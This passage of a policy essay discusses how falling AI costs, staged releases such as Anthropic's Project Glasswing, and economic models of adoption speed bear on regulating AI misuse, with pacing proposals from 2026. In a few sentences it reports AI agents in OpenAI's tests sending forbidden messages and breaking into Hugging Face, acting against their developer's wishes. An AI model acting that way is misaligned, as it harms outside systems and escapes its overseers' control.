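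The waiting times in the table are also overestimates for anyone who can avoid training a model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with suitable chips can then run a copy. Attackers may also steal weights that developers keep private. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that the best published models usually trail the best models overall by about eight months. Once the weights are available, an attacker pays only to run the model.

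### The adaptation buffer

Toner starts from the same falling costs in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A rule for the frontier, meaning the most capable current models, can concentrate on a few enormous computing clusters, while a rule for a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to cover more people every year. Toner compares this to nuclear bombs needing less and less uranium over time. Inspectors would begin with large enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

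So Toner wants governments to use the period before a capability spreads, the "adaptation buffer", to prepare. For cyberattacks, that might mean training the operators of power and water systems and planning how to recover. For biological weapons, it might mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and building systems that detect outbreaks early. Most of these measures would also help against an attacker who had no AI.

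There are two ways to lengthen the buffer: developers can delay wide access to the capability, for instance by keeping a new model private, or researchers can forecast it earlier so that preparation starts sooner. The time gained by forecasting doesn't depend on the model's cost. A ministry that learns in January what criminals will be able to do in December has eleven months to prepare, whether the model is cheap or expensive at the start.

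In August 2026, the research organisation RAND published an economic model of the first approach, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026). In the model, each actor compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors want the capability, which widens the gap between the number who want it and the number the authorities are willing to allow. Enforcement then gets harder every year even if the rules stay the same, and the authorities may eventually be unable to sustain it.

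Export controls and limits on cloud computing raise the cost of acquiring a capability, and a short calculation shows how much time that buys. If a control multiplies the cost by m, and the cost falls g-fold each year, an actor who was about to buy has to wait

delay = ln m / ln g years

If the cost of a capability falls 3.8-fold a year, a control that doubles the cost delays an actor who is waiting for a lower price by about six months, and one that raises it tenfold delays them by about 21 months. An actor who values the capability at more than the new price isn't delayed at all. These controls therefore work best on the least determined buyers.

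Sytsma concludes that controls give authorities a limited period, which they can extend if they find enforcement methods that don't get much more expensive as the number of actors grows. They should use that time to control access to whatever else an attacker needs to cause harm with the capability. Someone with the design of a virus still has to make it, and the materials and equipment may remain scarce after the models are widely available.

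### Sixty-three days

Anthropic's release of its Mythos models in 2026 gives a rough measure of one such interval. The company judged that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could repair important software first. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) dates the launch to 7 April.

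Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 has safeguards that pass requests about hacking to a weaker model. Mythos 5 is the same model without some of those safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it.

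| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Project Glasswing starts | 0 |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends it to about 150 more organisations | 56 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on general sale | 63 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 66 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | 85 |

The suspension followed an American government order barring foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that, to comply, the company had to disable the models for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the order on 30 June.

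The interval was therefore 63 days to the first general release, or 85 to the lasting one. Toner's buffer is longer than both. It started before 7 April, because Anthropic must have had the model for some time by then. It also ends later, because a criminal who bought Fable 5 in June still had to defeat its safeguards to use the dangerous capability. The buffer for this capability ends when a comparable model without effective safeguards is widely available, which would be around December 2026 if published models lag by the usual eight months.

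Rival developers may have been close behind Anthropic, which in May expected many companies to soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Price played very little part in keeping criminals from using Mythos Preview. The model cost more than twice as much per token as Fable 5, but that would hardly have deterred a thief who hoped to steal $1.5 million. Anthropic kept such people out by limiting access to a list of approved users, and a government order later closed access. If Anthropic had put the model on open sale in April, the higher price might have made ordinary firms hesitate, but it would not have deterred the buyers Anthropic was worried about.

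### What defenders did with the time

In the first six weeks, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Some organisations repaired them quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a version released shortly before.

Open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, did much worse. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Businesses using another Claude model to repair their own code didn't have to report flaws to someone else and wait, and they patched over 2,100 in three weeks.

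Anthropic noted that 22 May was early to judge, since the industry normally gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it. But Fable 5 went on sale 63 days after the launch, before the 90 days allowed for even a single flaw had passed.

More time didn't clear the backlog. After nearly five months, Garrity counted 26,153 reported findings, about a tenth of which had reached the software's maintainers. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 as fixed and its dashboard listed 421, but even the larger number is only 1.6% of the total. Garrity works for a company that sells data on software flaws, but the count comes from Anthropic's own records. The count probably overstates the remaining danger, because many findings are minor or mistaken. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3%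 that way.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and complains that Anthropic won't release the details. If he is right, criminals could already find many of the same flaws in April, and the restricted release protected people less than the dates suggest.

Finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them. The extra weeks helped organisations with their own engineers far more than they helped volunteers. Ee and Kraprayoon compare managed access to a pandemic lockdown, which is useful if somebody develops and distributes a vaccine in the meantime. They want governments to decide which hospitals, utilities and shared software need help first, pay for tools that work there, and send engineers to install them. They also say that a buffer delays useful products, makes a developer's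 claims harder to check, and favours the organisations given access.

### Where Toner's idea stops

Toner acknowledges that a buffer may not be long enough. Somebody might discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, with almost no warning. The repairs might also be too difficult. And Toner is pessimistic about governments' ability to cope if AI advances so fast that they face several new kinds of misuse within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

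The idea also covers only misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. Toner is much less confident that adaptation can protect society from losing control of AI systems, because society has no experience with machines more capable than people. A buffer protects people when a capability is safe with those who have it first and becomes dangerous as it reaches others, but an agent that acts against its developer's wishes can do harm while only the developer is running it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in OpenAI's own tests, so keeping them off the market for longer would not have prevented the breach.

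## How fast to adopt when the harms are unknown

Falling prices spread AI agents at a speed nobody chose, so it would be a coincidence if that speed were the right one. Economists have tried to work out what speed a government would choose if it cared about everyone affected but didn't yet know whether a new technology was harmful. Their answers range from adopting it everywhere at once to waiting for decades. Most of the disagreement comes from whether they assume people discover the harm by waiting or by using the technology.

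### If time reveals the harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) describes an economy in which each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be harmful, in which case a disaster happens at a random time. Sectors that can switch back then do so, but the others are stuck with a technology that does more harm than good.

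In this model the disaster comes no sooner if everyone uses the technology than if nobody does, so use teaches people nothing. They learn only from the passing of time, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. If µ is the chance that the technology is harmful and λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive, then µ changes at the rate

dµ/dt = −λµ(1 − µ)

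A sector should switch once its yearly gain exceeds µ × λ × η × the loss from being stuck, where η is the chance of being stuck.

As an illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman start µ at 20% and set λ at 0.05, so a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors using the new technology would be stuck, with damage of one to five times their output. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and the two technologies start out equally good. The table applies their formula to two rates of improvement for the new technology.

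| Years since the start | Sectors that should have switched, if the new technology improves 2.6% a year | The same, if it improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

In the model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly after the first decades. One reason is that damage grows in step with capability. The other is that faster growth puts more of the total benefit far in the future, so delaying a few years now sacrifices relatively little. The result may not hold for a technology whose damage is smaller than its benefit.

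The dates depend heavily on how quickly people learn. If a disaster would arrive after two years on average instead of 20, full adoption in the slower-growing case would take about eleven and a half years instead of 43, with nearly all of it in the last three. The best path in the model is then a late start followed by a quick climb. Falling prices are unlikely to produce that path, since a decline of 71% a year cuts the price of a fixed task almost 70,000-fold in nine years.

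Unregulated firms switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. In one of the paper's examples, a firm bears half the damage in a sector where the total would be four times the sector's output. After 30 years, firms in that example would have switched 92% of sectors, compared with a best share of 29%. Firms may also switch sectors in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman note that AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for a social media company.

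### If use reveals the harm

The economist Joshua Gans instead assumes, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), that people learn about a technology's harms by using it. His model has two periods. Full use of the technology for one period brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, damage d. Society chooses the share x of possible uses to adopt in the first period. If the technology is harmful, people discover this before the second period with probability x, so adopting a tenth of the uses gives a one-in-ten chance of discovering the harm. If they discover nothing, they become more confident that the technology is safe.

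Suppose b is 1 and d is 3, and society values the second period at δ = 0.9 times the first. Without learning, society should adopt the technology only if b − µd is positive, which means the chance of harm, µ, must be below one third.

If people can abandon the technology when they discover harm, full adoption in the first period is worth

b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b

At a 30% chance of harm, full adoption is worth 1 − 0.9 + 0.63 = 0.73. Waiting for a period would teach people nothing, and adopting the technology afterwards would be worth only 0.09. At 45%, full adoption is worth 1 − 1.35 + 0.495 = 0.145, while never adopting is worth nothing. Society should therefore adopt the technology fully in both cases, although at 45% it expects to lose 0.35 in the first period to find out whether the technology is safe. The value of full adoption reaches zero at a 48.7% chance of harm, and above that society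 should not adopt the technology at all.

A cautious trial doesn't work in this example. If the chance of harm starts at 45% and no harm appears in a trial covering a tenth of uses, the chance drops only to 42%, which is still too high to continue. The trial is worth running only if it covers more than about 68% of uses.

The calculation changes if adoption can stop growing but can't go back. The value of adopting a share x is then

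x(b − µd) + δ[b − µd + µx(1 − x)(d − b)]

as long as no news is reassuring enough for society to adopt the rest. The last term is the value of learning. People discover harm with probability µx, and the discovery protects only the uses they haven't yet adopted, 1 − x. Learning is therefore worth most when adoption is at one half. Setting the slope to zero gives

x = 1/2 + (b − µd)/(2δµ(d − b))

At 30%, this is 0.5 + 0.1/1.08, or 59%. At 45%, the formula gives 28%, but the value is −0.25, so society does better not to start.

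| Chance of harm | Best first-period adoption if people can go back | Best first-period adoption if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 59% |
| 35% | 100% | 46% |
| 45% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |

The January 2024 draft contains two formulas that don't follow from its expressions for value. They give a reversible threshold of 90.5% instead of 48.7% and, when the chance of harm is 30%, irreversible adoption of 77% instead of 59%. The errors don't affect the general argument, and the abstract of the published version, Gans (2025), still concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, especially when people can reverse it.

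The possibility of learning can speed up adoption even when it is irreversible. At a 35% chance of harm, a society that could learn nothing would refuse the technology, but one that learns by doing should adopt it for 46% of uses. At a 30% chance, learning lowers the best share of uses from 100% to 59%.

Gans also considers "lab learning", in which tests are equally likely to find a harm however many people use the technology. If adoption is irreversible and the chance of harm is 30%, society should then wait a whole period when the tests have more than an 18.5% chance of finding a harm that exists. With the same benefit and damage as before, the best first-period adoption share drops from 59% to zero.

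Gans expects laboratory tests to work well where they resemble real use, as with drugs or building materials, and less well where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A social media algorithm, for example, can look harmless in a trial and still change how a whole country argues. Agents probably require learning both from tests and from use, since developers found the most serious failures of 2026 in their own test records, while an insurer may learn of wrongly rejected claims only from its customers.

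### The value of being able to go back

Whether people can reverse adoption affects the result more than how fast they start. At a 30% chance of harm, the best policy is worth 0.73 if adoption is reversible and 0.28 if it isn't. When adoption is irreversible, choosing the best speed adds only 0.09 compared with adopting everything at once.

An insurer that still employs its clerks can turn off an agent the day it finds a fault. After three years without clerks, it may have nobody left who knows how to settle a claim. A high price for agents helps preserve these skills by keeping more people in their jobs, but only until the price falls. A firm could also pay a few clerks to stay in practice, whatever agents cost.

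Spending to reduce the damage also helps. If better backups and compensation cut d from 3 to 2, the best level of irreversible adoption at a 45% chance of harm rises from zero to 62%. Gans also recommends funding several different designs for AI systems, so that a country can switch if it discovers a fault in the dominant one. Nuclear power is a warning, because military needs shaped the early choice of reactors and safer or more efficient designs lost out.

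### What a high price achieves in the same model

The model can also show how close a cost barrier comes to the best policy. Suppose adoption is irreversible, a high price limits it to 10% in the first period, and the price then collapses. In the columns for learning with time, if a harm exists, tests have a 50% chance of finding it, regardless of how much agents are used. The benefit and damage are the same as before.

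| Policy | 30% chance of harm, learning from use | 45% chance, learning from use | 30% chance, learning with time | 45% chance, learning with time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone adopts at once | 0.19 | −0.67 | 0.19 | −0.67 |
| High price at first, then everyone adopts whatever people have learned | 0.10 | −0.35 | 0.10 | −0.35 |
| High price at first, then a regulator acts on what people have learned | 0.15 | −0.07 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
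| Best possible policy | 0.28 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

At a 30% chance of harm, if people learn only from use, the high price does more harm than good even with a regulator. People lose most of a period's benefit, and 10% adoption reveals too little to make up for the loss. If people learn as time passes, the same price comes within 0.02 of the best policy. This supports Ord's version of the cost-barrier argument, which relies on learning by waiting.

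But that benefit disappears if nobody acts. In the second row, how people learn makes no difference because everyone eventually adopts the technology. The price still halves the loss at 45%, but only because fewer people suffer the damage for one period.

Market prices control adoption more crudely than a careful regulator would, because they don't reflect harm to outsiders and don't rise when somebody discovers a fault. After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, such a regulator might have slowed the spread of similar agents for a while, but OpenAI cut the price of one of its models by 80% nine days after acknowledging its part in the breach. Prices also fall in steps, so the cost barrier can disappear before anyone has finished learning to use agents safely.

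A high world price for computation has one advantage over most laws, since nobody has to agree to it or enforce it. It slows firms in every country, including those whose governments would never sign a treaty.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. The firm learns both as the scale grows and as time passes. The regulator doesn't know how much the firm has learned or how much it discounts harm to others.

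Their solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it were deciding on its own evidence alone, and caps the firm there for the period. Below the cap, the firm does as it likes and pays nothing. As evidence comes in, the regulator decides whether and how far to raise the cap for the next period.

In a simple case, a regulator that puts the chance of harm at 30% would cap adoption at 59% in the first period. If no harm appeared, it would lower its estimate to about 15% and lift the cap. If harm did appear, adoption would stay at 59%.

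Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst case. Their argument assumes that the firm worries less about harm than society does. If such a firm stays below the cap, it has probably learned something bad about the technology, and society would want it to hold back too. The cap therefore lets society benefit from the firm's private knowledge when that knowledge makes the firm cautious, and limits the damage when it makes the firm optimistic. They also prove that, when the technology can take only a finite number of levels, this is the only policy that both has this worst-case guarantee and would never give the regulator reason to replace it later.

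A cautious cap that limits the worst case may not do well on average, since it may delay a technology that turns out to be safe. The proof also doesn't cover firms that are more cautious than society would like, such as a hospital that turns down a useful agent because it fears lawsuits. The paper doesn't specify where the limits should be, who should set them or how to enforce them.

A limit on the pace of adoption can start from how long a regulator takes to respond. If a regulator wants the use of agents to no more than double before a correction is in force, it can allow use to double once a year if it needs twelve months to respond, or four times a year if it needs only three months. Institutions that respond faster would therefore let society adopt agents sooner at the same risk.

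### Taxes, bans and tests

Acemoglu and Lensman calculate a tax that would make each sector wait for the right length of time. The tax equals the expected damage that the sector's firms would leave others to bear. In the sector where damage is four times output and firms bear half of it, the tax would start at 71% of output and fall to 19% after 30 years without a disaster. To set it, a government would need to know the likely damage in every sector, which it rarely does.

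A single tax for all sectors requires less information than a separate tax for each, but it can't change the order in which they adopt. Sectors that do a lot of harm to other people and little to themselves still adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest temporarily banning the technology in the sectors where it could do most harm and letting the others choose whether to adopt it. A government could combine this with a general tax. For agents, that might mean allowing them to settle small insurance claims but banning them from chemical plants' shutdown systems, regardless of the price of tokens.

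*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) describes another weakness of taxes. A firm that has seen no disaster may stay just optimistic enough to continue, even though society would stop given the same evidence. Under a tax proportional to the firm's activity, this can go on until the losses are enormous, but a hard limit prevents it. The price of computation is in effect a proportional tax on every task, except that it falls each year.

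*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) examines what to do when developers and regulators honestly disagree about the danger. Making a developer pay for the harm afterwards works if both expect the same amount of harm. But an optimistic developer expects a small bill and releases the system anyway. A developer also can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. A tax in advance could correct for optimism, but the regulator would need to know what the developer believes, and developers would pretend to be pessimists to lower the tax.

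In their model, the best policy is a compulsory test on a limited number of users, after which the regulator approves the system or has the developer withdraw it. The chance that a test with n users produces useful information is

(n/κ)^α

where κ is the smallest test that is certain to produce it, and α is less than 1. If α is 0.5, a test with 1% of κ users has a 10% chance of success. Small tests are therefore much better value than in the two-period example, where a tenth of the uses gave only a tenth of the chance. Which assumption is right depends on the fault, since some faults appear only when many agents interact.

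Other industries already test this way. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced such trials for financial products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since followed. American and German authorities run similar programmes for self-driving cars.

The policy works only if the regulator can withdraw the system. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a test of this kind is not useful if a release is final, and that the regulator should then simply allow or forbid the release. Publishing a model's weights is close to final, because nobody can recall the copies.

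Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as a real example of a developer testing a model before wider release. The example only partly fits, because Anthropic chose the users itself and no regulator used the results to decide whether the model should go on sale. Staged access works as a test only if someone can stop the next stage.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

Most of these policies govern how widely people use a technology. The proposals developers and researchers made in 2026 mainly concern how fast developers improve their best models, and high prices for customers hardly affect that pace.

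In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the second essay's five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier itself.

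Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

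If time horizons double every three months, a wait of 60 to 90 days is two-thirds of a doubling to a full doubling. It would slow progress by less than that, because the developer could keep using the previous model in the meantime. The longer wait matches how slowly developers have noticed trouble. At OpenAI, 68 days passed between the agents' first forbidden message and the security alert, so a 14-day wait would have ended long before anyone understood the problem. But the wait applies to building the next model, and the agents broke into Hugging Face during training and tests, which could continue during the wait.

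In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, a different economist from Joshua Gans, analyses four other options from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The table also includes Amodei's wait. The last column shows what an inspector would have to check. It follows Gan's account except for the wait, which needs much the same evidence as the nine-month lag.

| Proposal | Example | What an inspector would have to check |
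|---|---|---|
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | 60 to 90 days | Which model the researchers use |
| Older models for AI research | A lag of nine months | Which model the researchers use |
| Pause in improving models | All computing power serves customers | That none of it trains or improves models |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | What each part of the computing power does |
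| Limit on risk | 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per company per month | The risk itself, as outside experts judge it |

The limit on risk comes closest to what society cares about, but it is the hardest to measure. It also allows more risk than it seems to. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk of catastrophe every month would together have about a 30% chance of causing one within a year.

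Gan asks whether a government could promise both a limit on monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year. Gan's example covers the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgment that this period would last 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control. Surveys of AI researchers give much lower medians, of 5 to 10%, but Gan finds that the two promises are compatible under the same conditions if the starting risk is lower and the monthly limit is scaled to match.

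In one plan, a developer spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then starts its original model development schedule a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development takes an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. If safety research is at least 69% as productive as the example assumes, the developer can keep both promises with this plan. At exactly 69%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years' service. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the developer can't keep both promises under any plan.

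Slowing down can raise the risk. If safety research achieved nothing, the minimum shares of computing power would add 5.4 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, because developers would spend longer running dangerous models they hadn't learned to control. With a research lag long enough to use up the whole year's delay, the increase would be 16.8 points.

Amodei argues that the chance of harm from AI depends on how carefully developers build and test their models, rather than being fixed. The two-period model above fixes this chance in advance, which leaves out one benefit of delay. Koh and Sanguanmoo show how to include it by letting a harmful technology become safe as people work on it, and their speed limit remains the best policy in the worst case.

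### Lost benefits, rivals and capture

Delaying adoption also harms people. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In the two-period example with a 30% chance of harm, there is a 70% chance that the technology is safe. If it is, society loses 41% of a period's benefit by capping adoption at 59%, and the cap prevents no damage.

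Regulation can also discourage inventors who were doing no harm. Gans cites Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. These drawbacks are a reason to limit restrictions to uses where a mistake would be large or permanent. They are a weak argument against a 60-day wait before a new model helps to build another, because customers could still use the model during the wait.

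Rivals are a more serious problem for anyone who wants a long delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped improving its models. A single 90-day wait might fit within that lead, but repeating it with every generation of models could use the lead up. In a September letter, the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the leading AI laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework and let third parties verify it. That would stop American companies from overtaking a competitor that paused, but it wouldn't bind a foreign laboratory that didn't join.

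A country that waits to adopt AI agents can learn from the failures of those that adopt them sooner. Gans notes that this gives each country a reason to leave the experimenting to others, so together they learn too little. Waiting helps a country avoid harms that fall mostly on the adopter, such as an insurer's double payments, but it offers little protection if another country's agents break into computers across the border.

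The leading companies could also write the rules to suit themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. Guerreiro and colleagues consider this a significant risk, and Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's critics accuse it of this. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% on the morning it announced its own waiting period. Investors may have thought the rules would cost the company little or hold back its competitors, but one morning's trading isn't enough evidence to establish that.

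The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a related problem in a proposal from OpenAI. The proposal explains how federal law would override state laws in much more detail than it explains how to measure risk, where to set the thresholds or who would do the assessments. If Congress passed it in that form, the states would lose their powers before the federal system meant to replace them could work.

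Limits on how fast companies adopt agents could unintentionally favour large companies. If a regulator let every company double its use of agents each year, a company with a million agents could add a million, while a newcomer with ten could add only ten. The regulator could avoid this by capping the total number of agents in an industry and reserving part of each increase for new firms. It would then have to decide who gets a share, and the companies with the most to gain would have the most money to spend on influencing that decision.
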